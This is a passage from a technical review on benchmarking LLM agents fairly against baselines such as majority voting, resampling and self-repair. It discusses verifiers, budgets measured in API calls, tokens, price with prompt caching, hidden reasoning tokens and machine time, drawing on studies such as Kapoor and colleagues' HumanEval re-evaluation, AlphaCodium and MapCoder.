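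The ceiling applies to verifiers that accept or reject answers. A verifier that gives scores can instead pick the top-scoring answer, and its accuracy is then limited by how often answers near the top of the scale are correct. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that choosing by a combined score from many verifiers reached 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with language-model judges. On GPQA, however, the same score reached about 43%, while a single judge call reached 46% to 49%.

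Even a useful verifier can lower an agent's score if the agent makes only one attempt at each problem. Iyengar examined a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with one attempt each. When the agent submitted only fixes that a language model rated at least 50% likely to be correct, its score fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

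### Judging against counting

If there are no tests to run, a system can ask the model to pick its best answer or take a majority vote. Mirzaei compared the two methods using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Each model wrote eight answers to each of 150 questions, then picked one. Mirzaei also counted which answer was most common among the same eight, so only the final step differed.

| Model size and benchmark | Model picks | Majority vote | Lead of the vote in points (95% interval) |
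|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 (3.3 to 13.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 (6.0 to 17.3) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 (0.7 to 10.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 (11.3 to 24.0) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 (−0.7 to 5.3) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.7) |

The vote won clearly with the two smaller models, by 5.3 to 17.3 points. At 7B its lead was 2 points or less, too small to distinguish from zero with 150 questions. The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time, so its choices depended little on the content of the answers.

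Mirzaei's data suggest that the gap shrinks because the 7B model rarely disagreed with the majority, rather than because larger models are better judges. It disagreed on only 8 of the GSM8K questions and 24 of the MATH-500 questions. When it disagreed and one of the two answers was right, its pick was correct only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. To beat the majority vote, a model would have to be right in more than half of these cases. The samples are small, and a larger model could behave differently.

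Hu's experiments used a 35B model from 2026. On hard MATH problems, having a model of the same family choose among five answers scored 3.2 points lower than a majority vote. A newer and larger model therefore does not guarantee that this kind of selection will beat voting, although Hu's prompts and problems differed from Mirzaei's. Verifiers trained for the task may do better. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which one beat majority voting at about the 7B scale.

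Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one made almost no difference on that benchmark. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote added 4.8 points when choosing among 64 answers.

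A majority vote should also count equivalent answers together, but a simple program may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Hu gained 4.7 points over an ordinary majority vote on MATH by grouping mathematically equivalent answers. A researcher will overrate an agent if they compare it with a majority vote that splits equivalent answers.

Counting matching answers also works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer. Two correct programs seldom have the same text, and two essays almost never do. For these tasks, having a model choose among the attempts may be the best method available. On LiveCodeBench, this scored 3.5 points higher than taking the first program.

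### Giving both sides the same information

An agent and its baseline should have the same evidence for choosing an answer. If the agent can run a programming problem's public tests, the baseline should be able to resample until a program passes them. If either side uses the hidden grading tests to choose its answer, its score is a pass@k and should be compared with the other side's pass@k.

If public tests overlap with the grading tests, using them to choose an answer can inflate the score. Hu checked for overlap on only 50 of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems and therefore describes the 80.5% obtained with public tests as an upper bound.

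Self-correction experiments have the same problem if the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the reference. If each version of an answer has an independent 40% chance of being right, an agent allowed three versions will succeed 78% of the time, which is its pass@3, even if its criticism is worthless. Stopping at a correct answer also prevents a later revision from spoiling it. Mirzaei notes that when Huang and colleagues did not use reference answers to decide when to stop, asking models to correct themselves often made their answers worse.

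An experimenter can make the comparison fair by hiding the reference answer from both the agent and the single model. Comparing the agent with the single model's pass@3 would also be fair, but it would show only how the agent performs when something else can recognise a correct answer.

### Kapoor and colleagues' HumanEval experiment

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues re-evaluated three programming agents with some of the highest reported scores on HumanEval. They were Reflexion; LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution step by step; and LATS, which searches through a tree of alternative programs. All three can run the example tests that come with each problem. As far as Kapoor and colleagues knew, nobody had compared these agents with simply trying again until those tests passed.

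They built three baselines that did so. Retry made up to five calls at temperature 0, while warming raised the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5 over the five calls. Escalation began with the cheap Llama-3 8B and moved through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4 whenever a program failed. These are averages over five runs on all 164 problems, at April 2024 prices:

| System | Accuracy | Total cost |
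|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |

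Warming matched the best agent at less than half the cost. LATS cost more than 50 times as much as warming and was less accurate than a single call to GPT-4. The results were similar with older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and LATS cost $360 with those versions.

LDB, with GPT-4 writing the programs and GPT-3.5 debugging them, cost less than warming and was more accurate than one call to GPT-4. The differences near the top are small, since one problem is worth 0.6 points. The experiment showed that the published scores gave no good reason to credit debugging and reflection for the gains. It did not show that these methods are useless, and Kapoor and colleagues thought they might still help on harder programming tasks.

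The agents and the baselines also had slightly different information. According to the paper's settings, LATS and Reflexion had the model write extra tests. The model could have written similar tests for the baselines, so this is part of the agents' design rather than outside help. The extra tests may even have hurt the agents, because a mistaken test can make an agent abandon a correct program.

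Escalation shows how the verifier limits accuracy. It scored 4.6 points below a single call to GPT-4, although it could call GPT-4 itself. Some wrong programs from the cheaper models passed the example tests, so the system never called GPT-4 on those problems.

Later that year, Stroebl and colleagues, three of the experiment's authors, wrote that their new findings weakened the case that Kapoor and colleagues, among others, had made for resampling to raise accuracy. The 2024 comparison also graded programs with HumanEval's original tests, which miss many bugs. Grading with HumanEval+ would probably lower both the agents' and the baselines' scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

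HumanEval is now of little use for such comparisons. In Hu's tests, Qwen3.6-35B solved about 84% of HumanEval+ on its first attempt, and choosing perfectly among five attempts would have solved only four to six more of the 164 problems. Some of the baselines are also dated. Warming requires control of the temperature, which Claude Haiku 5.5 no longer reliably allows. Many current models reason at length before answering, so a single call can include some of the checking and revising that LDB and Reflexion added outside the model.

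## Counting API calls per problem

Experimenters can count API calls even if the provider discloses neither the model's size nor its hardware, because the program that runs an agent sends every request itself. A call is also the same unit for every model, whereas different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Readers can often estimate how many calls an older result took from the description of the method, even if its developers recorded no token counts or costs.

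The number of API calls measures the budget well when both systems use the same model and their calls are about equally long. Comparing a majority vote over five answers with one over ten meets both conditions. Most agents don't meet them because their calls vary in length. One call may return a single score and the next a complete program with an explanation.

### AlphaCodium's hundred calls

AlphaCodium is an agent system for programming contests. It prompts a model to restate the problem, explain the example tests, outline two or three solutions, rank them and write six to eight more tests. The model then writes a program, which AlphaCodium runs against the tests. If the program fails, AlphaCodium prompts the model to correct it. *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman, 2024) reports 15 to 20 model calls per solution. Its pass@5 results use five complete solutions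 per problem, which takes about 100 calls.

Ridnik and colleagues compared AlphaCodium with AlphaCode on CodeContests, the set of contest problems published with AlphaCode. In its largest runs on the test problems, AlphaCode generated 100,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. Li and colleagues, who developed AlphaCode, had not reported how many calls this took. Ridnik and colleagues assumed one call per program but arrived at a million calls per problem, and concluded that AlphaCodium used 10,000 times fewer. However, in the 10@k scores that Li and colleagues reported, all ten submissions come from the same k programs. At one call per program, AlphaCode would therefore have made 100,000 calls per problem, about 1,000 times as many as AlphaCodium.

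The advantage also depends heavily on the model inside AlphaCodium. Ridnik and colleagues tried three, and each happened to score about as well as AlphaCode did at a different number of samples:

| Model used by AlphaCodium | Test problems solved with about 100 calls | AlphaCode samples needed for a similar score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 1,000 (16.4%) | 10 |
| DeepSeek-33B | 24% | 10,000 (25.4%) | 100 |
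| GPT-4 | 29% | 100,000 (29.6%) | 1,000 |

These ratios are rough because AlphaCode could submit ten programs and AlphaCodium five, and because Ridnik and colleagues give one range of calls for all three models. Still, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 multiplies the apparent saving by a hundred with no change to AlphaCodium's design. A better model can produce a saving of this size without AlphaCodium. Ridnik and colleagues mention that AlphaCode2, a successor built on a fine-tuned Gemini Pro model, needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode with a million. The models' training data may also differ. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode only on data older than the test problems, and outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of GPT-4.

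Comparing AlphaCodium with a direct prompt to the same model removes these differences. On the test problems, GPT-4 had a pass@5 of 12% with a single well-designed prompt and 29% with AlphaCodium. But five direct attempts take five calls, while five AlphaCodium solutions take about 100. A fairer baseline would make 100 direct calls and use the example tests to choose five programs to submit. Ridnik and colleagues did not run this baseline, so some of the 17-point gain may come from the extra calls.

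### Calls of different lengths

MapCoder divides a programming problem among four agents. The first makes up similar problems and solves them, the second turns these examples into plans, the third writes a program from the most promising plan, and the fourth debugs it. If debugging fails, MapCoder moves on to the next plan. Islam, Ali and Parvez (2024), in *MapCoder*, recorded both the calls and the tokens it used. These are averages per problem, compared with one direct call to the same model:

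| Model and benchmark | MapCoder calls | MapCoder tokens | Tokens in one direct call | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, HumanEval | 17 | 10,410 | 260 | 40 |
| ChatGPT, MBPP | 12 | 4,840 | 290 | 17 |
| ChatGPT, CodeContests | 23 | 34,950 | 800 | 44 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 15 | 12,750 | 430 | 30 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 8 | 4,960 | 570 | 9 |
| GPT-4, CodeContests | 19 | 38,700 | 1,110 | 35 |

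On HumanEval with ChatGPT, MapCoder used 17 times as many calls as a direct attempt and 40 times as many tokens. Matching calls would give ChatGPT 17 direct attempts, which would use less than half of MapCoder's tokens, while matching tokens would allow 40. With GPT-4 on MBPP, the two methods nearly agree, at 8 and 9 attempts. Calls therefore can't be converted to tokens at a fixed rate, even for one agent system.

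Much of the difference is text that the agents read. In *MapCoder-Lite*, Lee, Cho and Choi (2025) ran MapCoder with the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 165 CodeContests problems. MapCoder made 3,095 calls, read 5.08 million tokens and generated 1.60 million. That is about 19 calls and 40,000 tokens per problem, close to the figures for GPT-4, and three-quarters of the tokens were input. Each agent has to read the problem again, along with any examples, plans or programs it needs from earlier agents.

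Other multi-agent systems multiply tokens by similar amounts. In *AdaCoder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four of these systems and their own, also called AdaCoder, on HumanEval with six open models of 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. They reported token use as an increase over one direct call, so a 10.44-fold increase means 11.44 times as many tokens. The table converts their figures to totals and averages them over the six models.

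| System | Tokens, as a multiple of one direct call | Relative change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaCoder | 3.6 | +70% |
| AgentCoder | 11.4 | −8% |
| INTERVENOR | 11.7 | +19% |
| Self-Collaboration | 21.5 | −11% |
| MapCoder | 24.0 | +39% |

Two of the systems used more than ten times as many tokens as a direct call and solved fewer problems on average. AdaCoder used the fewest tokens of the systems and solved the most problems, probably in part because it starts with a plain attempt and makes a plan only if that attempt fails the sample tests. This is good evidence that one multi-agent design can use tokens far better than another, but weaker evidence that AdaCoder beats repeated sampling, because Zhu and colleagues compared it with only one direct attempt. Three or four direct attempts, checked against the same sample tests, would have used about as many tokens as AdaCoder.

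AgentCoder had looked much better in its developers' own tests, which used larger models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *AgentCoder* that it raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 57.3% to 79.9%. By their count, its three agents used 56,900 tokens on HumanEval with GPT-4, compared with 138,200 for MetaGPT's five agents and 183,700 for ChatDev's seven.

### Self-repair against independent samples

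In self-repair, a model writes a program, is given feedback on how it failed and tries to fix it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this works better than writing new programs on the same budget.

Their procedure starts with n_p independent drafts. A program runs each draft on the problem's unit tests and stops if one passes. Otherwise the model reads each failed draft with its error message and writes n_fr responses, each consisting of an explanation of the error and a repaired program. The drafts and their repairs form a "repair tree", and the number of programs in it is

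$$k = n_p + n_p\,n_{fr}$$

The baseline is the same model's pass@k, where k is the number of programs the agent system generates. For example, ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, so the baseline is pass@20, while two drafts with ten repairs each make 22, so the baseline is pass@22. The same tests stop the search and grade the programs, which gives both sides a perfect selector.

The results depended on how the tree divided its budget between drafts and repairs. Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, which ranges from introductory exercises to contest problems. Ten drafts with one repair each gave 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 independent programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent programs. The best setting for GPT-4 beat its baseline by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest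 numbers of drafts, but it gained up to 34% on the contest problems alone. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5 up to 3%.

A simplified calculation shows when repair should win. Suppose that on a certain problem a new program succeeds with probability p, a repair of a failed draft succeeds with probability r, and all attempts are independent. The whole tree then fails with probability

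$$(1-p)^{n_p}(1-r)^{n_p n_{fr}}$$

while the baseline fails with probability (1 − p)^k. Repair wins if r is greater than p. This is hard to predict because both probabilities tend to be high on easy problems and low on hard ones. GPT-4's repairs worked 28.8% of the time on the introductory APPS problems and 8.6% of the time on the contest problems, but fresh attempts also fail more often on the contest problems.

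Repairs of the same draft are not fully independent, which helps explain why many drafts with few repairs work better than the reverse. Suppose every draft is wrong, but any repair will fix 30% of drafts and no repair will fix the rest. Ten drafts with one repair each will succeed 97% of the time. Two drafts with ten repairs each will succeed only 51% of the time, because repairs after the first add nothing. The measured difference was much smaller, but it went in the same direction for all the models.

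Olausson and colleagues thought the main obstacle was the model's diagnosis of its own errors. They asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

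With explanations from GPT-4, a stronger model, GPT-3.5 also beat its own independent samples at every budget. But the budget in this experiment counts only programs, not explanations. With n_p initial drafts, n_f explanations for each failed draft and n_r repairs for each explanation, k is n_p + n_p·n_f·n_r. Ten drafts with one explanation and one repair each count as 20 programs, although they can take 30 calls, ten of them to GPT-4.

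### Replacing samples with tokens: pass@t

Even when one response contains both the explanation and the repair, it may be longer than a new program. Olausson and colleagues acknowledged that their formula could exaggerate the benefits of self-repair for this reason. They therefore repeated the analysis with a measure they call pass@t, which pairs the average pass rate with the average number of tokens the model generated to reach it:

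$$\text{pass@}t = \mathbb{E}[\text{tree contains a passing program}] \quad\text{at}\quad t=\mathbb{E}[\text{tokens generated}]$$

The experimenter fixes k in advance for pass@k, but measures the number of tokens for pass@t, since it depends on how long the responses are and how soon a program passes. The experimenter then plots pass rate against tokens for both methods and compares the curves at the same number of tokens.

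The change can favor either side. Suppose a program takes 200 tokens, and an explanation with a repair takes 300. A full tree of ten drafts and ten repairs uses 5,000 tokens, enough for 25 independent programs instead of the 20 that the formula allows. But if at least one draft passes on half of the problems, the model writes no repairs for those, and the average falls to 3,500 tokens, enough for only 17 or 18 independent programs.

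Olausson and colleagues calculated pass@t in two ways. In the batched version, the model writes all the drafts in parallel, then all the repairs if no draft passes. In the sequential version, it writes one draft, tries to repair it and starts a new draft only if the repairs fail, stopping at the first success. Both versions showed the same main trends as before, including GPT-4's gains on APPS. Self-repair looked somewhat less useful in the sequential version, especially when the model already had a high pass rate, probably because independent sampling can also stop at its first success there, which saves the most tokens on easy problems.

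Pass@t counts only the tokens the model generates. A repair call also takes the failed program and its error message as input, so counting input tokens would be less favorable to self-repair.

### Self-repair with newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested self-repair on seven models released in 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had up to five attempts at every HumanEval problem and saw its previous program and the error message after each failure. All seven scored 5 to 17 points higher than with their first attempts alone. These gains are weak evidence that the feedback helped, since five attempts would usually beat one even without it.

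For four of the models, Arimbur also sampled five independent programs per problem. The table shows the results for all 164 problems. The self-repair call counts are calculated from the published number of problems solved in each round. The resampling call counts are based on the assumption that the model always wrote all five programs.

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Repair calls | Resampling calls | Repair tokens | Resampling tokens |
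|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 341 | 820 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 268 | 820 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 236 | 820 | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 225 | 820 | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Self-repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling, and it solved at least as many problems with every model except the smallest. The saving seems to come from self-repair stopping as soon as a program passes, since Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 of the 164 problems on its first attempt. Arimbur attributes the saving to repairs being shorter than complete new solutions, but the average call in the repair runs used more tokens than the average resampling call (475 against 282 for Llama 3.3 70B).

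Resampling could also stop early. With the same first-attempt success rate, Llama 3.3 70B would need at most 276 calls, one for each problem and four more for each of the 28 it failed at first. At 282 tokens per call, that is about 78,000 tokens, well below the 112,000 for self-repair. The same calculation also reverses self-repair's saving for the other three models. First attempts in the resampling runs may have failed somewhat more often because they used a higher temperature, but the margins are wide enough to allow for a good many extra failures.

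The accuracy results are also harder to interpret because self-repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, whereas Olausson and colleagues had used 0.8 for both. Arimbur notes that a controlled test would need to run self-repair at a temperature above 0 too. The differences in accuracy are also small compared with the variation between runs. With Llama 3.3 70B, self-repair beat resampling by 2.4 points, or four problems, but two runs with the same basic repair prompt scored 90.9% and 87.8% after two repairs.

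The newer experiment shows that self-repair now works with small models and simple prompts, despite doubts in earlier work, but it doesn't establish that reading an error message is a better use of tokens than starting again.

### What a call count leaves out

A call can use more tokens without changing the call count. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step about each error before fixing it, two rounds of repair added 12.2 points instead of 6.7, with the same limit on calls. Hidden reasoning can increase the tokens per call much more. In the main HumanEval experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 162,000 tokens excluding its thinking and about 994,000 including it.

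Developers can also pack several steps into one call. Ridnik and colleagues describe AlphaCodium's stages as conceptual and sometimes combine several in a single structured response to save resources. An agent could therefore halve its calls while generating almost the same text. Some APIs also return several independent samples from one request. Ten samples obtained this way count as ten attempts for pass@k, even if the log shows one request.

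Counting API calls requires a separate rule for failed calls, such as requests that time out or responses that the next step can't read. Lee and colleagues found that small models often broke the strict format that MapCoder's agents use to pass information to one another, which stopped the process. When Arimbur ran Qwen3 32B with its thinking mode on, 18 of the 164 problems failed because of API errors or because the software could not extract the program from the response. If an agent automatically repeats such calls and the baseline does not, the agent gets extra attempts that a count of successful calls leaves out. If neither repeats them, some of the difference in scores may come from the software around the model.

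Counts of API calls usually leave out tool calls. AgentCoder's "test executor agent" is a Python script that runs the tests and passes any errors back to the model. Huang and colleagues found that removing this script, which makes no model calls, lowered AgentCoder's HumanEval score with GPT-3.5 from 79.9% to 64.0%. AdaCoder has a similar component that uses fixed rules to repair indentation, cut off unfinished functions and add missing imports. Removing it lowered pass@1 by an average of 9.6%. A direct baseline could use the same scripts, but a researcher who matches only model calls may overlook them.

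Even calls of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. Li and colleagues compared versions of AlphaCode with about 1.15 billion parameters each. Changing one part of the network's design raised the sampling rate on a specialized chip from 0.37 to 4.74 samples per second. The two versions solved 17.3% and 17.0% of the problems with 10,000 samples each. Counting only samples would hide the fact that the slower version needed almost 13 times as much chip time.

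Some commercial modes, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy (both from 2025), work on several lines of reasoning in parallel and return one answer per request. Suppose such a mode makes eight attempts and picks the best. One call to it is then a best-of-eight system, and an agent that calls it ten times makes 80 attempts. A researcher who compares one call to this mode with a ten-call agent on an ordinary model will log one call against ten, although the systems make eight and ten attempts. Response times may not reveal the difference, because the attempts run simultaneously. Token totals will reveal it only if the provider includes the hidden attempts in the usage it reports.

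## Counting tokens, money, computation and time

Counting tokens instead of calls accounts for differences in call length, but an experimenter still has to decide which tokens to count and whether to convert them into money, computation or time. Each choice makes some designs look more efficient than others.

### Which tokens to count

The narrowest measure covers only reasoning tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave systems equal budgets of these, which they call "thinking tokens". Researchers who run an open model can count them exactly, but users of commercial models depend on the provider's figure. The measure tends to favor multi-agent systems, because agents can do part of their work in visible messages to one another, which are not counted, while a single model that works through the same steps before answering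 uses up its budget.

Completion tokens include both reasoning and visible output, such as answers, tool requests and messages between agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, used this measure for customer-service agents. In their pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. They reasoned that matching total tokens would mostly penalize a multi-agent system for reading the same prompts several times. In a later run with a Gemini model that reasons before answering, the ratio was 16.9 to 1, and reasoning made up 82% of the model's output. Counting only completion tokens favors debates and agents with long histories because it leaves out everything the model reads.

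Total tokens include both input and output. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists messages between agents as a separate category, alongside the text that tools return. A message can enter the total several times, because it counts again whenever another agent reads it. If one agent writes 300 tokens and four others read them, the completion count rises by 300 and the total by 1,500. The total also weights input and output tokens equally, although output tokens cost more money and take more machine time. This favors systems that read little, such as repeated sampling from a short prompt.

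Token use can vary so much between runs that the choice between mean and median matters too. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,196 runs by agents on industrial maintenance tasks. The tenth of runs that used the most tokens accounted for 42.5% of all tokens sent to the model. During the competition's development phase, the mean was 110,000 tokens per run and the median was 54,000.

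### How resent context grows

Most of an agent's input is text it has already processed. Google's Gemini API, for example, is stateless, meaning the model handles each request independently. The program that runs the agent therefore has to resend the instructions and history with each call, unless it shortens them.

Suppose the first call has s input tokens and each turn adds a tokens to the history. The input on turn t is then s + a(t − 1) tokens, and over T turns the agent reads

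$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[s+a(t-1)\right]=Ts+\frac{aT(T-1)}{2}$$

Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds 500 tokens, 200 generated by the model and 300 returned by a tool. If the model rereads the whole context on every turn, over 20 turns it reads 135,000 tokens (40,000 of instructions and 95,000 from earlier turns) and writes 4,000.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. A 40-turn run reads 470,000 tokens, while two separate 20-turn runs read 270,000 in total. Both options write 8,000 tokens, so they use the same number of completion tokens, but matching on total tokens favors the two shorter runs.

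Context growth can also favor a multi-agent system. If four workers take five turns each, each worker reads 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens, and together they read 60,000 instead of 135,000. A lead agent's calls would reduce this saving, and requiring the workers to read one another's histories could eliminate it.

The value of *a* depends partly on how the provider handles hidden reasoning. Google returns "thought signatures", encrypted records of a Gemini model's thoughts that let it continue a line of reasoning in the next call. They count as input tokens when the program sends them back.

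### Prices and prompt caching

A dollar total weights each kind of token by its price. Any customer can calculate it, and it works for systems that use several models. But the price of a token also depends on whether the provider has processed the same text recently.

When a model reads a prompt, it calculates an internal state for every token. With prompt caching, the provider stores these states and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives four relevant rates for Claude Opus 5.5, per million tokens: $4 for ordinary input, $5 for input that the provider stores for five minutes, $0.20 for input it retrieves from storage and $20 for output. These are the costs of the 20-turn run, assuming that the program stores every new piece of text and each later call arrives in time to use it:

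| | Tokens | Without caching (cents) | With caching (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sent for the first time | 11,500 | 4.60 | 5.75 |
| Input resent | 123,500 | 49.40 | 2.47 |
| Output | 4,000 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Total | 139,000 | 62.00 | 16.22 |

Caching cuts the cost of the run by 74%. It also raises output's share of the cost from 13% to 49%, although output makes up 3% of the tokens.

Caching helps long-running agents most, because a single short call has nothing to reuse. Repeated sampling can reuse the problem statement across attempts, but much of its cost usually comes from output tokens. Agents with different instructions can't share a cache if their prompts differ starting at the first line. A slow tool can also cancel the benefit, because the cache expires while the agent waits. Caching for an hour instead of five minutes costs twice the ordinary input price.

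Yang and Shi reproduced their recorded costs to the cent by pricing uncached input, cached input and output separately. Their records also closely matched the providers' bills, at $6.87 against $6.86 for Google and $1.67 against $1.69 for OpenAI. Charging all input at the full rate would have overstated the Gemini agent's cost by 42%. Multiplying all input tokens by the list price will usually inflate an agent's cost more than a single model's. This mistake is easy to avoid with Gemini because, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, the usage data for each response include a separate count of cached tokens.

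Other pricing rules favor particular designs:

- Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. Independent attempts suit this well, but an agent can't put its 20 turns in one batch because each turn depends on the one before.
- Fast mode doubles the price for up to 2.5 times the output speed. A million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 can therefore cost $10, $20 or $40.
- On Claude Haiku 5.5, a request with more than 100,000 input tokens costs five times as much per token. Dividing a long context among several agents can avoid this.
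- A web search costs one cent, as much as 2,500 uncached input tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, and the results count as input as well.

A dollar figure is therefore hard to interpret without the date, the model and the discounts that each side received.

### Hidden reasoning in Gemini 2.5

Tran and Kiela audited the reasoning-token counts for Gemini 2.5 by comparing the budget they requested, the number of thinking tokens the API reported and the length of the thought text it returned. They estimated that length by multiplying the word count by 10/7. The table shows their averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require linking four facts. In the multi-agent "sequential" system, a planner divides each question into steps and a different agent handles each step.

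| Requested budget | Single call, reported | Single call, visible | Sequential, reported | Sequential, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 177 | 84 | 670 |
| 1,000 | 637 | 354 | 599 | 721 |
| 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 | 1,681 | 977 |

At a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, the API reported 1,687 thinking tokens for the single call, but the visible thought text contained only about 359. Tran and Kiela describe the reported count as inflated by a factor of 4.7 and suggest that it may include reasoning steps missing from the text.

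The gap between 10,000 and 1,687 arises because the requested budget is an upper limit on thinking, and the model doesn't have to use all of it. The same happened with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model whose thinking tokens the researchers could count directly. With a limit of 10,000, a single call used 1,462 on average, while a multi-agent "ensemble", a form of best-of-N, used 6,230. Two systems with the same limit can therefore do very different amounts of reasoning.

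According to Google's developer guide, the API returns a summary of the model's thoughts but counts and bills the full thoughts, which could explain the gap between 1,687 and 359. A summary can be much shorter, so the reported count may well be right. The figures for the smallest budget also seem to measure different texts, because the single call's visible thoughts averaged 124 words, too many to be just part of the 90 tokens that the API reported.

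Outsiders cannot settle the question because the full thoughts are hidden. They could not distinguish a correct count shown with a short summary from a count that included something else. Yang and Shi's checks on the newer Gemini 3 Flash are somewhat reassuring. In all 1,614 calls that came with a usage breakdown, the reasoning and visible tokens added up exactly to the completion total. But Google supplies all three numbers as well as the bill, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other. Another 123 calls came without a breakdown, and a researcher counting only reasoning tokens would have missed them.

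The choice of count affects the comparison. At the largest budget, the single call and the sequential system were almost equal by the API's count, but the sequential system produced 2.7 times as much visible thought text. It makes several calls, each with its own summary, so it would probably show more text even if both systems reasoned equally long.

Tran and Kiela matched the requested budgets, the only quantity they could set directly. For the newer Gemini 3 series, Google recommends named levels such as "low", "medium" and "high" instead of a numerical budget, which it warns may give unexpected results with Gemini 3 Pro. Even for earlier models, Google Cloud calls the numerical budget a "soft upper limit". Yang and Shi used a Qwen model through an outside service, where their limit on tokens per call applied only to the visible text, so the model could exceed it while reasoning.

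### Operations and memory transfer

Computation can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a model performs. A common estimate is two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Many providers don't publish parameter counts for their commercial models, so outsiders can usually make this estimate only for open models.

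If two systems use the same model, this estimate is proportional to their total tokens, so it gives the same ranking as a token count. It is more useful for comparing systems that use models of different sizes.

The number of operations is a poor guide to speed because chips also spend time moving data. A processor has to load the model's parameters from memory before it can use them. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it needs to load the parameters only once for the whole prompt. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the processor must load the parameters again for every new token.

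Wunderlich and colleagues included this in their cost estimates. Let P be the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, B the number of requests the machine handles together, F its operations per second and M the bytes it can load per second. For each output token, a request's share of the machine's time is the larger of

$$t_{\text{operations}}=\frac{2P}{F} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\text{memory}}=\frac{P\,b}{B\,M}$$

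Wunderlich and colleagues assumed a 70-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter, running on eight Nvidia A100 chips with 16 requests at once. Under these assumptions, the operations for one output token take 14 microseconds and the memory transfer takes 176. The machine calculates and loads data at the same time, so the output token takes the longer of the two times, 176 microseconds. An input token takes about 14 microseconds, because the operations are the bottleneck unless the prompt is very short. An output token therefore takes over 12 times as much machine time as an input token, for the same number of operations.

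In the 20-turn run, output accounts for 3% of the operations but 27% of the machine time (0.7 of 2.6 seconds, without caching). Measuring compute by machine time instead of operations therefore favors systems that read a lot and write little.

Wunderlich and colleagues calculated these times instead of measuring them, and the results depend on the assumed number of simultaneous requests. If the machine handled only one, an output token would take about 200 times as long as an input token. On a machine that serves a single user, parallel attempts have an advantage over an agent that makes one call at a time, because they can share each load of the parameters. The formulas also leave out the stored states of earlier tokens, which the processor has to load for every new token, so they underestimate the time that long histories take.

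### Elapsed time

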